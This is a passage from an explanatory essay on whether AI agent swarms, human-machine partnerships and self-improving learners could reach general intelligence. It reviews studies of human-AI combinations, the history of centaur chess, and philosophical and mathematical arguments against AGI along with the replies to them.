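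Anthropic's large run, which it also announced that month, was a search. About 950 Claude agents went through DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. In early October its function was still unknown. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's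 AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

Databases are among the easiest things to split between agents. If all 950 agents worked the whole time, they put in a total of about 20,000 hours, which would have taken a single agent more than two years. Dividing the work clearly saved time, but this doesn't show that the swarm could recognize anything a single agent would have missed.

The Navier–Stokes run is harder to judge because a single agent might have needed much less computing. If all the agents worked throughout, the run took 880,000 agent-hours, and one agent would need about a century to use the same amount of computing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that a swarm of four used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent,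 and the swarm could finish in half the time. In general, using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens.

Going from one agent to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, so if Ord's estimate held that far, the swarm would be worth 3⁴ to 5⁴ (81 to 625) times a single agent. One agent could then have matched the swarm in between ten months and six years, using at most about 6% of the computing. A team of 100 might have needed one to three months. These figures extrapolate far beyond the small swarms in which the pattern was found, and they assume that an agent can keep working sensibly for years. They do suggest that the main benefit to OpenAI of using 10,000 agents was getting an answer within the week.

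A later proof allows a very rough comparison. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a proof that the equations can blow up with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) discussed it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* AI did a lot of the work, but two experts directed it, and they had been thinking about the problem before OpenAI's announcement. A proper test would run the same model on the same problem with the same total computing power, once with 10,000 agents and once with 100.

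### Whether agents buy speed or intelligence

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mostly increases speed. Many agents can get through many problems quickly, but the gains in solving harder problems shrink fast as more are added and may stop altogether. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Naam also finds that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have shown.

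Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's own research, where tokens used per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. A shortage of chips for experiments could produce this gap even if the agents were excellent. Naam also admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

People who use such teams every day also tend to praise their speed. In Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a software consultant recalls spending much of the day waiting for one coding agent to finish. He now directs a system that runs from two to more than a hundred copies of Claude, which can exchange messages, and he expects this way of working to change the industry as much as AI coding itself did. The system belongs to his client, a hedge fund with a large stake in Anthropic.

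Ord had hoped that swarms would scale worse than they do, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. His figures are still compatible with Naam's view, because the two are measuring different things. If giving one agent ten times as many tokens raises its score on a hard test by 10 points, then by Ord's estimate, using ten times as many agents would raise it by 5 to 7 points. A swarm can therefore be a fairly efficient substitute for longer thinking and still gain little, if longer thinking itself gains little.

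The best reply to Naam is that speed and intelligence are hard to separate when a computer can check the answer. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a proof in a week. Working alone, it will probably fail for decades. If 10,000 agents make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds within the week is over 99%, and a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt. For anyone who needs the proof, the group can do something that one agent can't. But if the proof needs an idea the model never produces, every copy will fail. And without a checker, someone would have to read 10,000 proposed proofs, most of them wrong and many of them convincing.

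Coordination may also improve as models do. Mollick had expected that people would have to design how agents are organized, at least for a while. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he now thinks he was wrong, because organizing work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also expects larger gains once agents learn to coordinate productively. The best evidence for this view is the rise from at most 36% to 85% in the hidden-profile experiment, because those teams had to overcome one of the main weaknesses of groups. This is only one experiment, but most of the careful studies that found teams disappointing used models from 2025 or earlier.

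Epoch AI has added a limit on useful parallel work to the usual growth models of AI self-improvement. For example, a company with a million automated researchers would gain little from another million if all of them were waiting for the same training run to finish. With this limit, the outcome also depends on how quickly new technology raises it.

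## Human-machine combinations, 1960 to 2026

Agent teams usually work for people, who choose the problem and judge the answer. People may have guided the search for the CRISPR-like enzymes more closely than Anthropic suggested. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed such a partnership in 1960, when getting an answer from a computer could take a day with a programmer and then a week's wait.

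### Licklider's symbiosis and Engelbart's clerk

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) began with a record of his own working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, mostly by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. He once compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each used a different measure of noise, so he spent hours on calculations to make them comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

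Licklider wanted computers to take over this clerical work. The person would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer turned the hypotheses into models and tested them against data. The person would also handle very unlikely situations and any case for which the computer had no routine. The computer could remain narrow because the person would cover everything else.

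Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, since machines would probably outdo the brain in most of its functions one day. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, although he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

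In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, described an architect working at a screen with a computer as "clerk". The architect decides on the shape of a building. The computer draws the excavation and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart attributed the resulting intelligence to the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods.

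He also proposed pursuing the quickest gains first, starting with better tools for programmers, and using them to make further gains. This resembles recursive self-improvement, except that people remain part of the process.

### The rise and decline of chess teams

Chess has the longest record of how human-machine partnerships perform as machines improve. In "freestyle" tournaments, players may use any help they like, and a person who plays with computers is called a centaur.

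Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first big freestyle tournament in June 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points lower than those of some opponents. They used three ordinary computers and four commercial chess programs. In the final they beat a team led by a Russian grandmaster by 2.5 points to 1.5.

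Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to examine positions deeply. He rated "weak human + machine + better process" above a strong computer alone, in a passage reprinted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*. One tournament with a four-game final is limited evidence for that conclusion.

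*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a larger comparison, had more mixed results. It used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge play from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams made up half the sample. They took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly less than half of the top places for low average error. This suggests that their moves were rather poor when they differed from Stockfish's choice.

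By 2014 the advantage of centaurs over engines playing alone looked small. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of the 29 rounds of a 30-player tournament, centaurs led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. The centaurs had played White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so an even split of colors would have given them about 54%. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap at least as wide as 24 wins to 13 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

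In one game, a centaur missed a winning attack because several engines rated it as no better than a draw. In later tests, Stockfish found the attack in about three minutes, while Houdini, another leading engine, needed 80 minutes to rate it even slightly favorable. A person who knew which engine to trust in such positions would have had an advantage. But people also lost time operating their computers and sometimes made mistakes doing so.

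Centaurs no longer had a visible advantage in a 2017 tournament. A partial ranking in a forum discussion, Ozymandias and Steamhammer's *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, puts an entry that played as a pure engine ahead of all the regular centaurs, though the best three were within 13 rating points of it. About 89% of games were draws, so it was hard for any entry to score much better than the others.

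People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where they can think about a move for days. Jon Edwards, who won the world championship that ran from 2020 to 2022, had earlier beaten strong opponents with moves their engines overlooked. Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, explains that neural-network engines had changed this within two years. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), only one of 120 games in that championship was won through play, leaving aside a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game and failed.

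People therefore seem to have stopped helping between 2014 and 2017 in games that last a few hours, and around 2021 or 2022 in correspondence chess. *Gwern about centaurs* similarly estimates that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, a product review on a site that sells chess software, disagrees. It calls the centaur the strongest player of all, even after AlphaZero, because of opening moves prepared over many years. A well-prepared centaur may be almost impossible to beat, but by 2022 the same was true of a good engine.

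Choosing between engines had been one of the person's main jobs in centaur chess. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice too.

### When two partners beat the better one

Chess is only one task, and an unusually favorable one for machines. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

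g = (combination's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation

If the better partner averages 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination averages 67.7.

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks only | 0.19 |
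| Tasks where people were better than AI | 0.46 |
| Tasks where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Every row except the first uses the better partner as the comparison. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as text or images. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, so their true average could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

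The last two rows matter more for the future because, as AI improves, more tasks move from the group where combining helped to the group where it hurt. However, in more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but too uncertain to mean much.

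Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% when working with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

A simple calculation shows why a pair can go either way. Let *b* be the share of cases in which both partners are right, *d* the share in which exactly one is right, and *s* how often the pair then trusts the right one. Its accuracy is

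b + s × d

If the person's and the machine's errors on bird photographs are independent, both are right in 0.81 × 0.73 = 59% of cases and exactly one is right in 36%. Trusting whichever one is right would give 95% accuracy. The pair has to beat the 81% that the person achieves alone.

| | Bird photographs | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners right (b) | 59% | 40% |
| Exactly one right (d) | 36% | 48% |
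| How often the pair must trust the right one to match the better partner | 61% | 69% |
| How often it did so, judging by its actual score | 86% | 60% |

The pair gains only if the partners make different mistakes and someone can tell whom to trust. If the AI were right only on photographs that the person also got right, knowing whom to trust would not help. With the hotel reviews, the pair could have gained a lot, but people who could hardly spot a fake were also poor at judging when the AI had missed one.

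### Results with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older kinds of AI that could not hold a conversation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

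The uncertainty ranges for −0.35 and the earlier −0.23 overlap widely, so the difference doesn't show that combinations are getting worse. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the job, which fits the idea that each should do what it does best. But the studies differed in many other ways, and the researchers had checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models at least a year or two old.

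In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied conversations and found a more favorable result. In their data, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, enough for the pairs to beat GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama still raised it by about 16 points.

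People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying it. But a conversation gives the model several chances to answer, which may explain some of the gain. In a second dataset, people received advice with explanations but could not reply. These pairs did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had got more out of it. This suggests that people can learn whom to trust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a new analysis of the 2024 data, likewise suggests that combinations may do better when people get explanations from the AI and find out afterwards whether their decisions were right.

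GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many of the questions it missed would be easy for the models of late 2026. If a model is right 99% of the time, a human partner can raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point. For questions with definite answers, conversation may therefore have the same future as centaur chess. It may remain useful for longer in work where the person knows something the model has no access to, such as what a client wants.

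### Linking people through AI

Some researchers use AI to connect large groups of people, rather than pairing one person with one machine. Louis Rosenberg, whose company Unanimous AI sells such a system, calls the method conversational swarm intelligence.

If 35 people hold a single hour-long discussion, each can speak for less than two minutes. Splitting them into seven groups of five gives everyone 12 minutes, but an idea in one group never reaches the others. Rosenberg's system therefore adds a language-model agent to each group. The agent follows the conversation, passes its main points to an agent in another group, and brings up points from elsewhere as a participant would. A good argument can then spread to all 35 people without anyone following seven conversations.

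In a 2024 study, Rosenberg and colleagues tested groups of about 35 people on Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles from an IQ test. People working alone averaged 45.6% and the connected groups averaged 80.5%, which the researchers equated to a gain of 28 IQ points. But a vote would also do much better than the average person. If 45% of people choose the right option out of eight and the rest spread their choices evenly, the right option wins easily. The groups should therefore be compared with a vote by the same people, and any gain over that would be much smaller than 28 points.

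A more radical proposal is to connect AI directly to the brain. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has argued that people need a much faster link to computers to keep up with AI. Decades earlier, Licklider had already called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", and Engelbart had pointed out that a person can affect the world only through "limited motor channels".

A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute. At five characters a word and roughly one bit of information per character, that is

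120 × 5 × 1 / 60 = 10 bits per second

The senses, by contrast, take in roughly a billion bits per second, according to a 2024 estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. An implant could help a lot if slow fingers are the problem. But Zheng and Meister found rates near 10 bits per second in many other activities too, which suggests that thought itself is slow, and an implant would not change that.

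Experiments with brain implants have so far restored lost abilities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had used an implant to produce 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. This is a remarkable medical result, but it doesn't show that a healthy person would think better with an implant than with a keyboard. If someone spends ten minutes judging an AI's work and one minute typing a reply, an instant link would save only the minute of typing.

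An implant might instead transmit things that are hard to put into words, such as a mental picture of a kitchen. That would be a stronger reason to build one, but it would require decoding much more than intended speech.

### What is left when the person leaves

A human-machine hybrid may owe all its breadth to its human members, like a network that hires people whenever its agents get stuck. In Licklider's division of labor, the person handles exactly the cases for which the computer has no routine. On this view, hybrids are useful but do nothing to turn narrow AI into general intelligence.

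One reply is that the person's share of the work can shrink. Whenever someone steps in, the system can record the unfamiliar case and how the person handled it, and developers can train the AI on those records. Evans and colleagues propose defined roles for people and agents, which would suit this approach because the AI could take over one role at a time.

The reply works only if the hybrid remains broad while the person withdraws. In chess the human share fell to almost nothing, and what remained was a chess program. The most direct way to measure the share is to remove the person and run the same tasks again:

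human contribution = hybrid's score − AI's score alone

In the experiments above, this is 90 − 73 = 17 points for bird photographs and 69 − 73 = −4 for hotel reviews.

The choice of tasks can change the answer completely. Suppose a landlord's office uses a human-machine hybrid to handle tenants' complaints, and 95% of the complaints are of familiar kinds.

| Complaints dealt with correctly | Hybrid | AI alone, first year | AI alone, third year |
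|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 95% | 60% | 94% |
| New kinds | 90% | 20% | 25% |

The person's contribution falls from about 37 points to 4 over all complaints, but only from 70 to 65 on new kinds of complaint. The AI has learned the routine work, while nearly all the generality still comes from the person. An office that looked only at the overall figure might conclude that it hardly needs anyone. A fair test would therefore use new kinds of task each year and keep the AI's tools and computing budget the same with and without the person.

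Counting how often people step in takes less work but is easier to misread, because an intervention might correct a spelling mistake or abandon the whole plan. Supervisors who have stopped paying attention also step in less often, so someone would need to check a random sample of the cases they left alone. Engelbart imagined a program that would review a record of someone's work and pick out the steps that contributed most. Such a program would help distinguish small corrections from important ones.

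Most experiments don't collect the figures needed for the more direct measure. Fewer than one in ten of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2026 included figures for AI working alone. Even those results show the human contribution at only one point in time. Researchers would need to repeat the same test with several generations of models to find out whether that contribution is shrinking.

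## Arguments that neither route can be sufficient, and the replies

Some philosophers and scientists think that a hybrid will always need some contribution from people, because neither self-directed learning nor teamwork among narrow systems can produce general intelligence. They often conflate three claims: that a route cannot work at all, that it cannot work without some further ingredient, and that it has not worked yet. Only the first, if true, would make it pointless to continue. If the missing ingredient is a body or human text, developers can try to add it.

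### Dreyfus on context and relevance

In the 1960s most AI researchers wrote explicit rules for computers to follow. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) argued that such rules could never capture everyday understanding. A knife means something different at a dinner table, in an operating theater and in a fight, so a program has to recognize the context before it can interpret the knife. But it can recognize the context only from other objects and words, whose meaning depends on a broader context, so every rule for identifying a context seems to need a further rule.

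A letter in The New York Review of Books illustrates the problem with the sentence "The book is in the pen." Anyone who knows the sizes of books and pens will take "pen" to mean a playpen, but in a James Bond film the book might well be inside a fountain pen.

Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they are always in a situation already. Someone eating dinner does not infer from the knife that they are at dinner. Dreyfus traced this ability to human bodies and needs, which computers lack.

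Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds. Rote association and simple formal problems such as tic-tac-toe suited computers well, and complex formal problems such as chess suited them partly. The fourth kind included riddles, translation and recognizing distorted patterns, and Dreyfus entered "None" for it in his table of program types.

Language models now translate well and can handle the "book in the pen" sentence, so that forecast failed. But they learned to do this from examples, and Dreyfus was arguing against written rules. He left open whether a "child computer" could learn its way to intelligence. His doubts about rules held up much better than the forecast. After EURISKO, Lenat spent decades on Cyc, a project to write down common sense as facts and rules, but the broad systems of the 2020s did not come from it.

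The regress also affects collectives of narrow agents, because an orchestrator that picked specialists by fixed rules would need more rules to decide when those rules apply, and so on without end. This suggests that a collective could still work, but only if some part of it learned to judge what is relevant.

Some of Dreyfus's early objections were much weaker. In his draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert mocks a claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against human players.

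In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) discussed systems that learn. He and his brother Stuart thought reinforcement learning was a step in the right direction and were impressed by a backgammon program that had learned through self-play. But they saw three obstacles to going further.

The first argument concerns generalization. Dreyfus tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army network trained to pick out photographs of tanks in a forest. It failed on new photographs because it had learned to detect shadows. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day, and those without were taken on a cloudy day. The photographs alone didn't determine whether to sort them by tanks or by shadows, so, on this argument, a learner has to share people's sense of what matters to generalize as they do.

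The second obstacle was working out which facts are relevant. A baseball manager choosing a batter might consider his overall average, his record in day games and his record against left-handed pitchers. A program could keep statistics on every combination of facts, but 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. The third obstacle was defining reward. A backgammon program can be rewarded for winning under the rules of the game, but no rule determines how satisfying each action in a person's life should be.

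Dreyfus was wrong to consider substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future and to think neural networks were getting their "deserved chance to fail". Networks trained on text acquired much of people's sense of relevance without a body and without anyone listing the relevant facts. However, Dreyfus had also argued that a learner must share enough human concerns to generalize as people do, and human writing may have supplied some of those concerns. His objection about reward has held up best, since self-directed learning still works mainly where a program can check the result.

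### No free lunch

Dreyfus's tank story has a mathematical counterpart in one of the "no free lunch" theorems. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other.

Suppose a lamp was lit on Monday and Tuesday, and two learners predict whether it will be lit on Wednesday and Thursday. One predicts that it will be lit on both days, and the other that it will be off on both. The table shows how many predictions each learner gets right.

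| What the lamp does on Wednesday and Thursday | Learner that predicts "on" | Learner that predicts "off" |
|---|---|---|
| On, on | 2 | 0 |
| On, off | 1 | 1 |
| Off, on | 1 | 1 |
| Off, off | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, the evidence from Monday and Tuesday is useless. The same holds for any number of days and any method of prediction.

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search, where a program tries different options to find one with a high score. For any two search methods *a* and *b* that never try the same option twice,

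Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here *f* is a possible problem, *d* is the list of scores found in *m* tries, and each sum runs over all possible problems. A method that moves toward better scores therefore does no better on average than one that moves toward worse ones.

The theorems apply to both routes. A system that rewrites its own learning method cannot raise its average performance over all possible problems. A collective cannot either, because a group of specialists with a rule for choosing among them is itself a learning method.

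But real-world problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. If a lamp has a 90% chance of being on each day, a learner that always predicts "on" gets an average of 1.8 predictions out of two right, while one that always predicts "off" gets 0.2. Nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average are noise. Of all possible on-off records of a lamp over 1,000 days, fewer than one in a thousand could be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the record. Legg and Hutter's score gives simple environments more weight for much the same reason.

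The theorems show that a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some explanations over others. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose structure suits natural images. But the theorems don't show that every subject needs a different bias. AlphaZero used nearly the same method for three games, and language models use one method for everything people write about.

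### Chollet on situations and friction

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet drew on the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that intelligence is always specialized for a situation. A human brain, for example, is good at the problems of being human. Chollet asked whether a newborn human brain would survive for more than a few days in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea.

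He also argued that most of what people can do comes from their culture, including books, tools and other people, so making one brain cleverer would have limited effect. Systems that improve themselves already exist, such as science, but progress gets harder as easy discoveries run out and a growing number of researchers spend more time coordinating. Science may therefore need many more people to keep making discoveries at the old rate.

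Chollet argued against runaway self-improvement, and his argument doesn't show that a machine could not reach human breadth. It is also much less of a problem for collectives, since he thought civilization as a whole does the improving. Language models fit his account of culture quite well, because they became broad by learning from culture's written record. They also show that a system can acquire much of human breadth without a human body or upbringing.

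The evidence is mixed on whether friction will prevent an explosion. Cotra estimates that AI must make researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress, which implies a lot of friction. But METR found that Anthropic's progress has probably doubled in speed, which suggests that friction has not kept the pace constant there.

### The wrong architecture

The entrepreneur Peter Voss makes a more practical objection in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science. He argues that narrow systems are difficult to join because they store knowledge in incompatible ways. Their designers also leave out abilities that general intelligence requires, including long-term memory, learning from a single example and awareness of one's own thinking, and engineers cannot simply "bolt on" these abilities later. Commercial pressure favors narrow systems too,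 because a dedicated Go machine will beat an equally powerful general one.

Voss calls the step from narrow AI to AGI "highly unlikely", not impossible. His central prediction has held. No chess or Go program grew into a general system, and developers did not build the broader AI systems of the 2020s by joining such programs together. But incompatibility between programs has been a less serious problem than he expected. A language model can call a chess program, a search engine and a proof checker because it can write the request each one needs and read the reply.

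Adding missing abilities has also worked better than Voss expected. For example, preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between requests greatly improved its results on ARC-AGI-3. Learning that changes the model itself during use remains harder to add, so he may still be right about that.

Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that neural networks themselves are a poor basis for AGI. One example is AlphaStar, which initially played only one of the three races in StarCraft II and could not adapt to unfamiliar maps, which even weak human players can do. DeepMind later covered all three races by training a separate agent for each. AlphaStar's limits were good evidence that self-play had not produced general intelligence, but weak evidence about neural networks as a whole. SIMA 2, also a neural network, can act in games and generated worlds that it did not train on.

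### Machines that are not in the world

In 2020 the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived Dreyfus's argument in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. They acquire it by growing up with a body among other people. Computers do not live in the world this way, so Fjelland concluded that AGI is impossible in principle. He also argued that finding correlations in large datasets is no substitute for learning about causes by acting.

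This is a serious objection to learning only in simulators or from text. A person learns how hard to grip a wet glass mostly by handling glasses. But the argument doesn't rule out a machine learning the same way, and Sutton wants to build agents that learn from this kind of experience. Unless Fjelland can also show that a robot could never take part in the world as a child does, his premises support only the claim that a general system needs experience of the world.

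The objection about causes also proves less than Fjelland intended. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, examines a similar argument by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and notes that a large enough network could represent causes and effects. It remains uncertain whether such a network can learn them from the available data. An agent that runs programs and observes the results can at least learn how its actions affect a computer. Physical work is a harder test, and robots still handle a much narrower range of tasks than language models do.

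### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a more radical argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an organism. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could list all its uses in advance. New uses also depend on what the user wants. Organisms have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive.

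Some researchers argue that an algorithm can only work within a set of possibilities defined by its designer, so it cannot discover truly new affordances, even if it controls a robot. If they are right, neither route can work. A self-directed learner would stay within its original set however much it practiced, and connecting several algorithms would only produce a larger algorithm.

But a system can produce something without having a list that contains it. Nobody lists all the sentences of English before speaking, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can describe uses for a screwdriver that none of its designers considered. People also work with a fixed set of muscles and senses. Roli and colleagues would have to show that human discovery does more than combine such elements, and that no computation could match it.

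Models already do fairly well when asked to name unusual uses for objects. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human answers matched or beat theirs. This is evidence against a strict limit on naming new uses. But naming uses on request is much easier than noticing during a flood that a door would make a good raft, and many of the chatbots' ideas may have come from human writing.

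The argument about goals is harder to answer with experiments. Today's agents mostly pursue goals that people give them. But general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and do what people can, does not obviously require goals that come from the need to stay alive.

### Systems too complex to model

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also argue that computers cannot have human-level intelligence. In their account, human intelligence is an ability of a complex system made up of the brain and body. Such a system keeps changing, interacts with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states. They argue that no mathematical model can describe its behavior well enough to reproduce it, and that computers can run only mathematical models.

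This argument would apply to any arrangement of computers, however they learned or worked together. Its weak point is the assumption that computers must reproduce the brain to match what it can do. AlphaZero plays better chess than any person without a model of anyone's brain, and a language model predicts what people write without simulating their brain cells.

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that chess has fixed rules while conversation does not. A model that learns from past conversations may fail when people invent new expressions or face a situation unlike any in its training text. This is a real weakness of models with fixed weights. But people also have to learn new expressions, and the problem seems to require continual learning, which Sutton wants to add.

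Landgrebe and Smith's book argues in one chapter that machines will not master human language. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who had five-minute conversations with both a real person and GPT-4.5 adopting a human persona picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A short chat is an easier test than the unrestricted conversation they have in mind, but the result still counts against Landgrebe and Smith's view of how little machines could do with language.

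### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) are the only critics here who say they have formally proved a case against AGI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program under a given size limit that behaves at least slightly like a person.

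The required standard is very low. With some reasonable probability, her method must produce a program *A* for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *Bₛ* is the set of behaviors a person might show in that situation. The number *n* measures how long a description of the situation can be. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly when *n* grows. If two of eight possible replies are human-like, choosing at random succeeds 25% of the time, so a program that succeeds 26% of the time might be good enough.

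Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time or data required becomes astronomical as situations become more complex. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which is true.
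3. Give the strings to the learning method as if they were situations, with the labels as behaviors. Test the program it produces on new strings, and repeat this several times.
4. If one of the programs clearly beats a coin flip, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, it almost certainly doesn't. The method has solved the puzzle quickly.
5. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that the puzzle is intractable, so a fast learning method cannot exist.

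The last step relies on a standard assumption in computer science, that certain hard problems have no fast solution.

Van Rooij and colleagues extend the result to systems built from parts. If engineers could quickly build models of separate abilities and quickly join them, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. This would rule out the collective route as well. The argument applies less directly to self-directed learning, because a system that learns from its own experience might become general without imitating people. AlphaZero, for instance, learned without any human games.

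Guerzhoy found a serious gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behavior, but the proof lets them come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Human behavior is much more orderly than such a source has to be. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn well from human behavior and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, so the contradiction in step 5 does not follow.

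The same reasoning would imply that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which networks have done well since 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof does establish something computer scientists already knew, that some data is too hard to learn from, such as data scrambled by a good cryptographic function.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior precisely and show that it is hard to learn, even for a method whose inductive bias suits it. Guerzhoy doubts that this is feasible but does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible. The rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem.

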